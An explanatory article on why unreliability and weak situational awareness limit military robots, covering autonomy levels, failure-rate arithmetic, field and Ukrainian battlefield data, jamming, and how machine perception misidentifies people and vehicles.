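# Reliability and situational awareness as limits on military robots

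## What military robots are and the case for holding them back

A military robot is a machine, mobile or fixed, that senses its surroundings, processes what it senses and acts for a military purpose. Only some carry weapons. Armies use them to clear roadside bombs, haul ammunition, guard borders and attack positions, and navies use them to shoot down incoming missiles. They are no longer rare. Ukraine's ground robots alone carried out more than 25,000 missions in August 2026, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month*.

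One argument against deploying military robots is that many are not yet safe in many environments, because they break down too often and cannot assess a situation well enough to match their use of force to it. Their clearest advantage is that they react faster than people do. How far these points apply depends largely on the robot and on how much of the work a person still does.

The PackBot, a bomb-disposal robot, runs on small tracks and fits in a soldier's backpack. It carries cameras, a radio and sometimes an arm, and it can enter a building ahead of the troops and set off booby traps. *Autonomous Military Robotics* (Lin, Bekey and Abney, 2008) cites press figures of more than 5,000 US robots in Iraq and Afghanistan and 10,000 roadside bombs neutralised by 2007. Supply vehicles do duller but equally important work. *Ukraine turns old BTR into rolling bomb* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that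 a soldier in Ukraine once walked for days to fetch ammunition while drones watched. Ground robots now make such trips.

Armed ground vehicles mount a gun on a similar chassis. The American SWORDS of the 2000s could carry a machine gun, a grenade launcher or anti-tank rockets. *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (Axe, November 2026) described an assault carried out entirely by such vehicles, which Russian drones defeated. In the air, the Predator attack drone flies itself to a set of coordinates, and an operator, possibly in Nevada, decides whether to release its missiles. The Phalanx, a 20-millimetre gun on the decks of warships, is the most autonomous of these weapons. Its radars search for incoming missiles and track them, and its computer evaluates the threat, fires, and checks whether the target is destroyed.

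Lin and colleagues use the word "robot" only for machines that make at least some decisions themselves, so a remote-controlled toy car does not qualify. Common usage also includes machines that a person steers throughout.

### Who steers and who fires

Military robots operate under three levels of human involvement. Under *remote control*, a person steers the robot and fires its weapon over a radio or cable link. Ukrainian troops used remote control to drive an old BTR armoured carrier, which they had turned into a bomb, into Russian lines. Under *supervised autonomy*, the robot acts on its own while a person watches and can stop it. For example, *Ukrainian troops scan the route with a laser, build a 3D map* (Mukhina, 2026) describes a ground robot that drove itself along almost 20 kilometres of pre-scanned route, leaving its crew free to look out for mines and Russian drones. Under *full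 autonomy*, the robot acts without supervision.

An *autonomous weapon* is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further action by a person. This category does not correspond exactly to the three levels. The US directive that governs such weapons, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines them to include supervised weapons that can attack without further input. Lundgren and Wood (2026) point out in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* that this definition also covers missile interceptors that have existed for decades, and even landmines. Lin and colleagues exclude landmines from their class of robots, reasoning that a pressure switch does not amount to processing.

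Governments have been slow to agree on a definition of lethal autonomous weapons. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service (2026), which briefs the US Congress, reported that international forums still had no agreed definition. By November Lundgren and Wood could cite one from the United Nations' expert group, which is close to the American wording but limited to systems that can carry out lethal attacks. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update to the American definition within 90 days, so that wording may change. People also routinely confuse the categories, which Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* calls dangerous in deployment.

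*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad et al., 2026) describes autonomy as a spectrum that applies separately to functions such as moving, sensing and engaging a target. Treating it as a property of the whole machine causes some of the confusion. The Predator, for example, flies largely autonomously, but people control its weapons remotely. Some machines can also switch between human and autonomous control. South Korea's SGR-A1, a fixed sentry gun that Samsung built for the border with the North, can let a soldier decide when to fire or fire by itself.

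Most military robots in use in 2026 appear to be under remote control, at least on the ground. The evidence is indirect but fairly convincing. Katola (2026) reported in *AI drives Ukrainian ground robots on 17-hour front-line route* that in December 2026 a Ukrainian manufacturer presented a 17-hour front-line route under AI steering as the first operation of its kind in the world. No firm would advertise that if self-driving were ordinary, and following a route is much easier than choosing whom to shoot.

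### Reliability, rules and law

*Reliability* is the probability that a system does what it is meant to do for a stated time and under stated conditions. Engineers often express it through the *mean time between failures*, the average operating time from one failure to the next. If failures occur at a constant average rate, a robot with a mean time between failures of 20 hours has a probability of e^(−10/20), or about 61%, of completing a ten-hour mission without a failure. That figure applies only under the test conditions. A robot tested on a dry range would have a different reliability, probably a worse one, in a muddy field under radio jamming. Hepworth and colleagues list narrow bandwidth, delay and unstable signals among the problems that civilian robots face in military use.

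*Rules of engagement* are a military authority's orders on when, where, against whom and how force may be used. They can differ from mission to mission. Whether they permit force often depends on *hostile intent*, the threat of imminent attack, which a soldier has to judge from behaviour and context.

These orders rest on the law of war, two of whose duties matter most here. *Distinction* requires attackers to target only combatants and military objects. A fighter who has surrendered or is too badly wounded to fight is no longer a lawful target, so a uniform alone does not make someone one. *Proportionality* forbids attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive relative to the expected military advantage. No one has defined "excessive" numerically. Lin and colleagues ask whether killing one high-ranking combatant could justify the deaths of five civilians, and observe that a robot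 may need an exact answer even though soldiers manage without one.

Mechanical failure and breach of the rules overlap. The first version of the US directive, from 2012, listed jamming, decoys and unanticipated battlefield situations among the causes of failure. In the passage that the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) quoted, an "unintended engagement" includes civilian damage beyond what the law, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. On that view, a weapon has failed if it hits the wrong house, even if its mechanism works perfectly.

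### Situational awareness

Situational awareness means perceiving what is present, comprehending its meaning and projecting what will happen next. Mica Endsley, a human factors specialist, defined these three levels in 1988, and each depends on the one below it. *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (2023) describes accurate projection as the hallmark of a skilled expert. It also describes the whole process as a loop in which a decision leads to an action, the action changes the situation, and perception has to start again.

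*Modeling and Measuring Situation Awareness in the Infantry Operational Environment*, a US Army study, adopts Endsley's definition of situation awareness and opens with a battle in which American soldiers lost it. On 17 November 1965, their battalion was marching quickly through the Ia Drang valley in Vietnam to get clear of an imminent B-52 strike. The soldiers had been awake for 60 hours and had set no observation posts on their flanks, and their column stretched over 500 metres of trail. Shortly after one in the afternoon, two North Vietnamese battalions ambushed them, and the Americans took 276 casualties.

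Endsley's levels distinguish the kinds of awareness that were missing. Perception would have meant noticing the enemy soldiers near the trail, but without flank posts hardly anyone was in a position to do so. Comprehension would have meant realizing that so many troops in that place were there to attack a strung-out column. The battalion commander later recalled trying to work out "what the hell was going on" well after the shooting had started. Projection would have meant predicting the point of attack early enough to halt the column or close it up.

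A present-day robot with a thermal camera on that flank might well have beaten the exhausted soldiers at perception, since such a camera detects warm shapes beside a trail. Working out whether the shapes were enemy troops, a lost American platoon or villagers, and what they were about to do, is a much harder problem. The case against deploying robots rests largely on this gap between detecting people and understanding the situation. The battle also shows that people can lose track of what is happening, so the fair comparison is with soldiers as they really are, tired and in a hurry.

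### The argument and the reply

Set out in steps, the argument is this:

1. Military robots fail too often outside controlled conditions.
2. They lack situational awareness: they may detect a great deal, but they comprehend and anticipate little.
3. They therefore cannot adjust their rules of engagement to circumstances.
4. So many of them are not yet safe to deploy in many environments.

The opposing claim is that robots react faster than people, and may therefore protect both soldiers and civilians better.

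Unreliability and poor situational awareness are separate reasons to hold military robots back. Unreliability alone would be enough to ground a robot, because an armed vehicle with a dead radio is dangerous however good its software, and a smarter robot may still get stuck in a ditch. Better engineering would not resolve the concern about situational awareness, since a robot that never broke down could still shoot the wrong person.

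The two arguments for holding military robots back also apply to different machines. A PackBot's operator interprets the situation and applies the rules, so the concern about awareness becomes how much a person can understand through a camera and a radio link. An autonomous weapon has no operator making those judgments for each shot. Most military robots are still remotely controlled, so the argument that robots are unreliable applies to far more of them today than the argument that they cannot adapt their rules. The second argument will apply to more robots as armies automate more functions.

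Military robots need little situational awareness in some environments. A Phalanx at sea faces fast objects flying at a warship, and few of those are harmless. The SGR-A1 does not have to tell friend from foe, because the South Korean army presumes that anyone who enters the zone it guards is an enemy, though that presumption would be wrong if a child wandered in. A system that is acceptable in one place may not be in another. The US Army used a land version of the Phalanx, with much the same gun and software, to shoot down rockets and mortar rounds in Iraq. It operated close to civilian buildings, where debris from a successful shot could land on people.

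The word "yet" matters just as much. It makes the argument a claim about present machines, and better sensors, software and tests could overturn it. The argument therefore differs from the moral view that no machine should ever decide to kill, which no test result could refute. Anyone who holds the argument in this form should be ready to give it up, one environment at a time, as the evidence comes in.

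The way engineers build robots helps explain why quick reactions and poor understanding often go together. Lin and colleagues describe a common design with three layers of software. The lowest works like a reflex, turning a sensor reading into a movement almost instantly. The highest plans, learns and deals with people, and the middle layer translates between the two. The lowest layer provides speed, but comprehension and projection have to come from the highest, where the problems are hardest. A robot can therefore react much faster than a soldier while understanding little of the situation.

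### Both sides in 2008

Lin, Bekey and Abney, members of an ethics group at California Polytechnic State University, put both sides into one early document for the Office of Naval Research, which sponsored the work. They were not the first in the field, as Lundgren and Wood also list papers by Guetlein, Sharkey and Sparrow from 2005 onward. Lin and colleagues feared a rush to deployment. Congress wanted a third of US deep-strike aircraft to be unmanned by 2010 and a third of ground combat vehicles by 2015, while the Pentagon's long-range plan for unmanned systems did not contain the word "ethics". They also said they meant to guide the research and not to encumber it, which is worth remembering given the study's military sponsor.

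Their first argument for military robots is that machines that process information quickly gain an edge as fighting speeds up. Requiring a person to watch every target could lose that edge. Robots also do not tire, panic or take revenge. They contrasted this with the poor record of human troops. In a US Army survey of troops in Iraq, about 10% of soldiers and marines reported having mistreated a non-combatant when it was not necessary. They therefore proposed the modest goal of a robot that behaved better than soldiers do, even if it sometimes erred.

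They treated rules of engagement as a smaller problem than the argument above suggests. They expected programmers to load the rules for each mission, but stressed that the rules themselves are vague and may contradict one another. They even imagined a robot with better situational awareness than the officer commanding it. Its sensors detect many children through the walls of a house, and it refuses the officer's order to attack. The inference from poor awareness to inflexible rules therefore needs support from elsewhere. They did, however, call telling combatants from non-combatants a "key difficulty", even for a robot held only to the human standard.

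Lin and colleagues were firmest about the risk of failure. A semi-autonomous cannon had killed nine South African soldiers in 2007, and they expected more such accidents. They argued that testing would not catch every fault, because battlefields produce situations that no test range contains and the software may run to millions of lines. They called this the first-generation problem, meaning that designers learn what mistakes a new robot makes only after it has made them. They still thought research could continue, but asked for rigorous testing and a gradual roll-out, perhaps beginning in zones of heavy fighting that civilians could be presumed to have left.

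## Breakdowns, lost radio links and battlefield losses

Ground robots mostly fail in the same ways as other small vehicles and radio equipment. Tracks come off or clog with mud, motors burn out and gears strip. Batteries run flat, and do so sooner in the cold. Dirt covers a camera lens, or a knock puts the camera out of line. Control software freezes or restarts in the middle of a manoeuvre. A gun can jam or fire late and, much worse, it can move or fire without a command. A robot in full working order can still tip into a crater or bog down in a field that was dry the day before. If the radio link breaks, a remotely controlled robot is useless even if it is undamaged.

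Jorge Rivero, a retired US Marine, drove a Talon bomb-disposal robot in Afghanistan in 2013. He writes in the Modern War Institute's *Networked for War* that the robot regularly lost its radio link, especially when a building or ditch blocked the line of sight, and that this was the most common reason his team's missions failed. The team leader then had to walk up to the bomb and disarm it by hand, which was the danger the robot was meant to spare the team.

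### The arithmetic of reliability

If failures arrive at a constant average rate, the probability that a robot runs for a time t without failing is

R(t) = e^(−t/MTBF)

where MTBF is the mean time between failures. The formula follows directly from the assumption. If a working robot always has the same chance of failing in the next minute, then a large fleet shrinks by the same proportion every hour, and steady proportional shrinkage is what the exponential describes. One consequence is easy to miss. Since e^(−1) is about 0.37, a robot has only a 37% chance of running for as long as its own mean time between failures. Most robots with a 20-hour figure will fail before 20 hours are up.

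A constant failure rate fits electronics in mid-life and random mishaps such as hitting a stump. It fits tracks and bearings poorly because they wear, so an old track is more likely to snap in the next hour than a new one. In new machines, the failure rate starts high and then falls, because bad soldering and loose connectors cause many early failures.

A robot needs nearly all its parts at once. Engineers call such parts "in series", and if they fail independently, their reliabilities multiply:

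R = R₁ × R₂ × … × Rₙ

Suppose a robot has seven essential subsystems, each with a constant failure rate and a mean time between failures of 140 hours. Each has about a 93% chance of lasting through a ten-hour mission, and multiplying the seven chances together gives the whole robot about a 61% chance. The seven failure rates of 1/140 per hour add up to 1/20, so the robot's mean time between failures is 20 hours. Improving one part barely helps. Doubling the track's mean time between failures would raise the robot's to only about 21.5 hours.

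Duplicating a part helps more. If two radios are each 93% reliable over the mission and fail independently, the chance that both fail is only about 0.5%. On a battlefield, however, failures are often not independent. One flooded ditch can short both the battery and the radio, and a jammer that covers both frequencies blocks both radios.

### What field studies measured

Jennifer Carlson and Robin Murphy, roboticists at the University of South Florida, did the classic work on how often ground robots break. Their *Reliability Analysis of Mobile Robots* (2003) followed 13 robots from three manufacturers over two years. The mean time between failures was about eight hours, and the robots were usable less than half the time.

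Their larger paper, *How UGVs Physically Fail in the Field* (2005), pooled ten studies covering 15 models of unmanned ground vehicle (UGV). One study came from the search of the World Trade Center ruins in 2001, another from the two-year record of the 13 robots, and the other eight from trials by a US Army test office at Fort Leonard Wood. Carlson and Murphy sorted each failure by its cause (a physical fault or a person), its effect on the mission, and whether the crew could repair it in the field. The mean time between failures was between 6 and 20 hours. In a 1997 trial of the Panther, a remote-controlled mine-clearing vehicle, testers counted 35 failures in 32 days.

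The studies differed on which part failed most often. In one, the effectors, the parts that move the robot or do its work, accounted for half of all failures, while in another the control system accounted for 54%. Carlson and Murphy also listed short radio range and too little bandwidth for video among the common causes. These are small samples of machines from 25 years ago, some of them prototypes, so the figures don't apply directly to a robot built in 2026.

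Newer public data rarely give hours between failures, which makes progress hard to measure. The Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive* cites a Ukrainian soldier whose unit sent one Termit, a tracked supply robot, on 18 sorties in a single month, during which it moved for 88.5 hours. At the old rates of 6 to 20 hours between failures, a robot would have broken down between four and fifteen times in that time. Either the unit repaired the Termit often or such machines have become considerably sturdier. The second seems likely, though soldiers presumably tell reporters about their best robot rather than their average one.

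Repair time matters as much as the failure rate. Availability, the share of time a machine is usable, equals the mean time between failures divided by the sum of that time and the mean time to repair. If a robot runs around the clock except when broken, and averages 20 hours between failures, a five-hour repair gives an availability of 80%, while a three-week repair gives about 4%. Rivero recounts that American teams in the Iraq and Afghanistan wars routinely shipped broken Talons and PackBots back to their makers in Massachusetts. Ukrainian brigades instead keep workshops of ten to twelve people within their drone battalions, which can make spare parts and return a robot to work within hours.

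Repairs are harder because the robots have so little in common. *Ukrainian Troops Are Getting Tons Of War Robots* (Griessel, 2026) counts about 550 models from 270 Ukrainian manufacturers and quotes an officer who complains that the motors, power connectors and even the nuts and bolts all differ.

### Three armed machines

The Uran-9, a Russian tracked robot of roughly ten tonnes with a 30-millimetre cannon, a machine gun and anti-tank missiles, had problems with its radio link, running gear, sights and cannon when Russia tested it in Syria. Andrei Anisimov, a researcher at a Defence Ministry institute, presented the results at a conference in St Petersburg in June 2018, according to Russian and Western defence media. The designers had promised control from several kilometres away, but among low buildings the link reached only 300 to 500 metres. Operators lost control 17 times for up to a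 minute and twice for up to an hour and a half. Rollers and suspension springs broke and needed repair in the field. The cannon fired late six times, failed completely once and could not fire properly on the move. The sights found targets only out to about two kilometres.

Anisimov reportedly concluded that robots of this kind would not be able to do their job in conventional combat for another 10 to 15 years. His account deserves more weight than most because he was describing his own ministry's weapon to a specialist audience. The manufacturer later said it had fixed the faults, and the Russian army accepted the Uran-9 into service in early 2019.

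The evidence is less clear for SWORDS, a small armed American robot in the same family as the Talon. The US Army sent three to Iraq in 2007. In April 2008, Popular Mechanics reported from a robotics conference that Kevin Fahey, the Army official in charge of ground combat programmes, had described a gun that moved when it should not have. Websites soon claimed that the Army was pulling the robots out of Iraq because they had aimed at American soldiers.

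The manufacturer, Foster-Miller, disputed this, and Popular Mechanics published a correction. According to the company, the robots were still in Iraq and had moved without a command only three times, all in testing before the Army certified the robot as safe in 2006. A wire had come loose in one case and a soldered joint had broken in another. In the third, testers had left a robot on a steep slope for more than two hours, and it slid back down after its motor overheated and shut off. The company then added duplicate wiring and double soldering.

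Foster-Miller had a commercial interest in defending its robot, but its account is specific and Fahey's remark was brief, so the company is probably right about where the incidents happened. Even by that account, a loose wire made an armed robot move without a command. The Army seems to have been wary of the robots. It kept them in fixed positions behind sandbags, and they had not fired a shot in combat by the time of the dispute.

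On 12 October 2007, during a live-fire exercise at Lohatla in South Africa, a twin-barrelled 35-millimetre anti-aircraft gun swung round and fired along a row of neighbouring guns, killing nine soldiers and wounding 14. The gun, an Oerlikon GDF-005, can aim by computer, and early reports suggested a software fault. Lin and colleagues cited the accident as a warning about semi-autonomous weapons. But in 2008 the South African press reported that the military's inquiry had blamed a broken pin in the mechanism that turns the gun, and had found that the crew were using manual mode.

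If the inquiry was right, the accident provides a lot of evidence about powered guns but little about machine decisions. No improvement in situational awareness would have saved those soldiers, but mechanical stops to limit the gun's swing, or a firing line with nobody in the gun's possible path, might have.

### Ukraine's ground robots in 2026

The largest body of experience now comes from Ukraine. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine reported in *UGVs have performed over 100,000 frontline missions* (2026) that ground robots had carried out more than 100,000 missions since the start of the year. Bidochko (2026), in *Ukraine’s Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival*, dates the count to 20 August and calculates that this is about one sortie every three and a half minutes. According to UNITED24 Media, monthly missions rose from 7,511 in January to 25,143 in August.

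The ministry describes these as supply and evacuation missions. In the 3rd Assault Brigade, according to Bidochko, about 95% of robot tasks are of this kind and 2% are combat. The brigade's robots delivered 30 tons in January 2025 and 300 tons in January 2026. Ukraine's record therefore provides extensive evidence on whether remotely controlled vehicles can reach their destinations, but very little on whether armed machines can identify whom to shoot.

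A mission count also gives no failure rate. For that one has to look at individual units and rescues, which vary enormously.

One Ukrainian soldier was stuck near Russian positions for 33 days. Bidochko reports that Russian forces destroyed six robots sent to reach him, and that a seventh brought him back alive after a 64-kilometre mission. Rivero describes what appears to be the same rescue, adding that the robot survived at least one mine blast and carried the soldier in an armoured capsule. He puts the soldier 64 kilometres inside Russian-held territory, but Bidochko's account of 64 kilometres as the length of the whole mission is easier to believe.

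Near Pokrovsk in March 2026, commanders sent a Bizon robot to fetch a casualty because they judged the route too exposed and too heavily mined for an ordinary vehicle. The robot travelled about 12 kilometres each way in a 12-hour operation. During the journey, it was hit by a first-person-view (FPV) drone, which a pilot flies into its target using a video feed, and the operators briefly lost contact with the robot. The wounded soldier survived. If the 12 hours cover both legs, the robot averaged two kilometres an hour, slower than walking pace, which gave the enemy more time to find it.

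Losses can also be low. A company commander in the 92nd Assault Brigade told Small Wars Journal (2025) that his unit had lost two robots in its last 60 missions, one to an operator's error and one to an FPV drone. That is a loss rate of 3.3% per mission, but with only two losses the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to more than 11%.

*Ukrainian robot commander calls ground robots “Persian elephants”* (Mukhina, 2026) reports an officer's estimate that robots near Kupiansk were lasting three or four missions in August 2026, down from 12 to 15. He blames FPV drones and mines.

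His estimate can be converted into a risk per mission by assuming that every mission carries the same probability p of losing the robot. A robot then lasts 1/p missions on average, counting the one on which it is lost. The earlier life of 12 to 15 missions implies a loss rate of about 7 to 8% per mission, and the current life of three or four implies 25 to 33%. (If the officer was counting only the missions from which robots returned, the rates are about 6 to 8% and 20 to 25%.) A robot has a 46% chance of surviving ten missions at a loss rate of 7.5%, but only about a 3% chance at 30%.

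Kupiansk cannot be typical of the whole front. At a loss rate of 25%, the army would have lost around 6,300 robots in August's 25,143 missions. Griessel gives Ukraine's target for 2026 as 50,000 robots, or some 4,200 a month, so the army would have been losing robots much faster than factories planned to build them, while still carrying out record numbers of missions. The average loss rate is probably well below 25%, with some sectors far above it. The Lowy Institute cites a Ukrainian officer who said that in some conditions robots fail to arrive four times out of five.

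### The assault by 28 robots

Armed robots attract more attention than supply robots but have a more limited record. The biggest test so far took place near Lyman, and the press reported it in early November. 24 Канал's *Первый в истории штурм с использованием исключительно роботов* (2026), a Ukrainian news report whose title means "the first assault in history using only robots", lists eighteen robots carrying paired AT4 anti-tank launchers, two carrying automatic grenade launchers for covering fire, and eight loaded with explosives to blow up in Russian trenches.

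Russian sources said they had stopped the robots with massed FPV drones and aerial bombs, though Russia benefits from that account. Axe expected the defeat to matter little, since Ukraine is building ground robots by the tens of thousands. Ukraine may be able to afford the losses, but the attack still failed, even if no one on the attacking side died.

Smaller attacks have gone better. 24 Канал describes a successful local assault in May by three robots, one of which drew attention while another delivered 300 kilograms of explosives to a Russian shelter. *Ukraine Clears Russian Position Near Kupiansk Using Only Robots* (UNITED24 Media, 2026) describes another case and reports an April announcement by the Ukrainian president's office that drones and ground robots had captured a position without infantry. According to the Lowy Institute, a machine-gun robot also held a position for about 45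 days. Staying still wears tracks and motors less than driving, so this case is better evidence about the gun, the link and the battery supply than about mobility. Armies publicise successes, and these cases are too few to establish a success rate.

### Enemy action and internal failure

Rivero writes that Russian drones destroy most Ukrainian ground robots, and a commander on the Kupiansk front told DW that the enemy was actively "hunting" them. Engineers call the ability to withstand attack survivability and treat it separately from reliability, so losing a working robot to a drone does not count as a reliability failure.

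The distinction between breakdowns and battlefield losses matters because the remedies differ. Better bearings can prevent some breakdowns, but protecting a robot from drones takes other measures, such as travelling at night. The distinction also affects how much a loss reflects on the robot itself. A soldier or a pickup truck on the same road would face the same drones, so a loss rate of 30% shows mainly that the road is deadly. A breakdown on an empty road is evidence that the robot is unreliable.

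In practice these causes overlap. A robot that gets stuck in mud, or stops because its radio link has dropped, becomes an easy target, and if a drone then destroys it, the unit will probably record the loss as a drone strike. The figure of four failures in five also counts drones and rough terrain together. Figures for enemy action therefore probably include a fair number of breakdowns, but nobody outside the units can say how many.

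### Danger to the robot and danger to people

Wrecking six robots in one rescue is less serious than hurting people, even if it looks like a disastrous reliability record. CEPA's *Mechanical Medics Transform Ukraine's Frontline* describes what can happen when people go instead: a drone killed the driver of an M113 armoured carrier on the way to a casualty, and six more soldiers were injured in later attempts to rescue the same man. A high failure rate in an unarmed supply robot may therefore be a reason to buy more robots, but hardly to send people.

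Some failures of unarmed robots endanger people. A robot may stop with a wounded passenger on board, or fail to deliver ammunition to a position that then runs out. Failures are worse when the robot carries explosives. The Lowy Institute mentions one carrying 12 anti-tank mines. If such a robot loses its link halfway, it leaves a large live charge on ground that civilians may later cross.

The danger to bystanders depends on how often a failure occurs, how likely it is that someone is within reach when it does, and how bad the result would be. Thrown tracks are common but almost harmless to bystanders. A loaded gun may move without a command only once in thousands of hours, but one such failure killed nine people at Lohatla. A single reliability figure that combines both kinds of failure is almost useless for judging safety, and proving that the rare failure is rare enough takes far more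 testing than counting the common one.

Many military robots, in many places, fail too often to be relied on to complete their missions, and Kupiansk is a stark example. Whether they also fail too often to be safe for bystanders is a question mainly about robots with guns or explosives, for which the public record consists of a few accidents and disputed incidents.

### Why jamming pushes armies towards autonomy

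A remotely controlled robot receives commands and sends back video by radio. A jammer transmits noise on the same frequencies, and the link fails once the noise at a receiver drowns out the signal. In open space a radio signal weakens with the square of distance, so if the operator is ten kilometres from the robot and an enemy jammer of equal power is one kilometre away, the noise reaches the robot 100 times stronger than the commands. Close to the ground, hills and vegetation can weaken the operator's signal further. According to 24 Канал, jamming is the main obstacle to repeating attacks like the one near Lyman on a larger scale.

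The Transatlantic Dialogue Center's *Ukraine's 'Future Force' Interview Series* calls connectivity the biggest constraint on ground robots. To stay connected, Ukrainian units use Starlink satellite terminals, ordinary radio, relay drones and fibre-optic cable. One unit told Asia Times that heavy jamming can cut its link completely, and that its delivery robot has 16 connection points and switches automatically to the best one.

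Each way of linking the operator to the robot has a weakness. Satellite service makes the army dependent on one provider, and Rivero says the terminals often have too little bandwidth for good video. He adds that jamming by a unit's own side also degrades radio control. Fibre-optic cable is immune to jamming, but it can snag or break, and its length limits how far the robot can go.

The remaining option is to make robots less dependent on the radio link. A robot without any autonomy can only stop when it loses contact, and drones overhead usually destroy a robot that has stopped. With some navigation software, it can drive back to where it last had a signal or carry on to its destination. This is a strong argument for autonomous driving, even for people who doubt that machines have good judgement. Ukrainian firms are working on such navigation, and the 17-hour drive under AI steering in December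 was part of this effort. In a tactic that 24 Канал calls "Griffon", heavy drones drop ground robots more than ten kilometres behind Russian lines, and the robots then head for their targets autonomously.

The same reasoning is much weaker for weapons, although the military temptation is just as great. A supply robot that takes a wrong turn without its operator loses the army a load of water and batteries, but an armed robot that chooses a wrong target may kill someone, and the jamming has removed the one person who could have stopped it. The 2012 version of the US directive on autonomous weapons required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to ensure that a robot which loses contact does not select and attack new targets by itself. Under that rule, a jammer can stop a robot from attacking new targets without destroying it, which gives an army under heavy jamming a reason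 to want weapons that the rule does not cover.

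## How machine perception mistakes people and objects

A robot that has lost its radio link depends on its own sensors and software to identify what is in front of it. Remotely controlled robots also use such software to mark possible targets on the operator's screen or, in the case of drones, to steer the last stretch of the flight. Later decisions depend on this identification, so a robot can't correctly apply a rule about civilians to a farmer whom its software has labelled as a soldier or failed to detect.

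### From image to label

Suppose a drone's camera points at a man walking along a line of trees. The lens focuses light on a sensor, which records brightness and colour as a grid of numbers. From a few hundred metres away, the man may cover only 40 pixels from head to foot, and every later step depends on those pixels. In poor light, electronic noise obscures the signal. Smoke and dust reduce contrast, vibration blurs the image, and a scratched or muddy lens hides part of it for the rest of the mission.

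A neural network, a program with millions of adjustable numbers, then processes the grid. Engineers tune these numbers on labelled example pictures until the network's outputs match the labels. *Detection* means finding regions that probably contain an object and drawing a box around each. If branches hide the man's legs, the rest of his outline may not resemble anything in the examples, and the network won't draw a box around him. *Classification* means giving each box a label from a fixed list. If the list includes "tank" and "truck" but not "tractor", the network may label a tractor as a tank. Most current detectors do both jobs in one pass.

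Classification mistakes can be crude. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* describes an October 2020 video demonstration in which an executive of a military sensor company showed software that could distinguish military from civilian vehicles. The software also marked a tree and a person walking through a car park as identical targets.

The software also gives each box a *confidence score* between 0 and 1 and discards boxes that score below a *threshold*, which someone has to choose before the mission. Raising the threshold reduces false positives, meaning reports of a target where there is none, but leaves more real targets unreported. No threshold eliminates both kinds of error unless every real target scores higher than everything else.

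Finally, *tracking* software links the boxes from one video frame to the next, using each object's speed and appearance. It can lose the man when he passes behind a truck. Worse, it can attach his track to someone else who walks out on the other side, so the drone follows a person no one selected.

### Darkness, dust and glare

*AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, November 2026) measured how much of this damage occurs at the first step. The researchers simulated nine kinds of bad conditions, each at three strengths, on two public sets of aerial photographs made for search and rescue, then ran three detectors of quite different design on the results. The table gives the share of people the detectors found at the greatest strength, from the worst detector to the best.

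| Condition | Low-altitude photographs | High-altitude photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 88–89% | 75–79% |
| Sun glare on water | 63–67% | 61–68% |
| Rain | 78–86% | 0–6% |
| Motion blur | 33–48% | 0% |
| Smoke | 30–39% | 15–41% |
| Dust | 5–16% | 7–10% |
| Low light | 0% | 0% |

Altitude probably explains little of the gap between the two columns for rain and blur. The simulation scaled the blur's length to the picture's size, so the larger high-altitude pictures got a 100-pixel blur and the others a 16-pixel blur, although most of the people were similar in size in both.

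The low-light result is more troubling because the simulated scene was a dim dusk rather than full darkness. Lowering the threshold would not have helped, because the detectors produced almost no correct boxes at any score. Vinaykumar and Kamasani also tried one detector on 300 real night photographs, and it found 2 of 759 people. The photographs showed lit city streets, unlike anything in the detector's training pictures, and the test had no daytime comparison, so darkness may explain only part of the failure. Adding darkened pictures to the training set raised the share found in the simulated dusk from zero to between 6% and 19%, but the retrained detector found only four people in the real night photographs.

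The two researchers are at a Texas high school, but they have published their code and results for anyone to check. Their test covers only ordinary cameras. Military robots often carry thermal cameras, which work in total darkness. However, a thermal image does not show the colour of an armband, and on a hot afternoon the ground can be as warm as a person.

Most of these failures give an operator no warning, because when a detector misses someone, the screen looks the same as it would if no one were there. Glare instead produced false detections, which an operator can at least notice. On the low-altitude photographs, it raised one detector's false positives from 33 to 655, so that only about half of its boxes contained a person.

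### Camouflage and deception

Enemies deliberately make objects harder to detect, for example by camouflaging vehicles. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (Stein, Eker and colleagues, 2026) reports how camouflage affected a military vehicle detector in tests by the Dutch defence research institute TNO. The researchers trained the detector on 360 photographs of uncamouflaged vehicles of 15 types. They scored it by mean average precision, a measure from 0 to 100 that rewards finding a vehicle, naming its type correctly and drawing a tight box around it. The detector scored 86.6 on uncamouflaged vehicles and 56.8 on 303 photographs of camouflaged ones. Branches and foliage lowered the score most, followed by netting.

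Most of these images were close-ups taken from the ground, and the vehicles generally remained easy to see. The detector mainly had trouble telling one type from another once leaves covered the turret or hull. That matters in war because the types included both the Russian T-90 tank and the German Leopard 2, which Ukraine uses.

Stein and colleagues then used an image-editing model to paint camouflage onto the vehicles in the training photographs, which raised the score on camouflaged vehicles to 69.9 without harming performance on uncamouflaged ones. Even drawing black bars across the vehicles raised it to 62.6. An army with many thousands of photographs, rather than 360, would presumably start with higher scores, so the absolute scores are weak evidence about fielded systems. The size of the drop caused by camouflage, and the fact that training recovered less than half of it, are more informative.

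Camouflage hides the features that a detector uses, while other tricks add false ones. Popular Science reports that researchers stuck tape on a 35 mph speed-limit sign to make the 3 look more like an 8, and a Tesla in self-driving mode accelerated towards 85. Other researchers stuck a paper label on an apple, and a program classified the apple as an iPod. Adding a second type of sensor makes deception harder but does not rule it out. *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space* (2026) reports an attack on detectors that combine ordinary and infrared images of vehicles. Common defences only partly reduced its effect.

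### Distribution shift

Camouflage and darkness are both cases of *distribution shift*, a difference between the data a system was trained on and the conditions it meets in use. Training reduces a network's average error on the training pictures but does not control how it responds to very different ones. The network may also have learned a shortcut. If every tank in the training set stands on sand, the network can reduce its error by responding to sand, and the flaw stays hidden until the network is shown a tank in other surroundings, such as a forest.

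Maven is the Pentagon's system for finding objects in drone and satellite images. According to ARI, a US policy group, it was trained mainly on images from American operations in Afghanistan and the Middle East, and it was of little use early in Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine until its developers added satellite images of that country. The problem was unfamiliar landscapes rather than a software bug.

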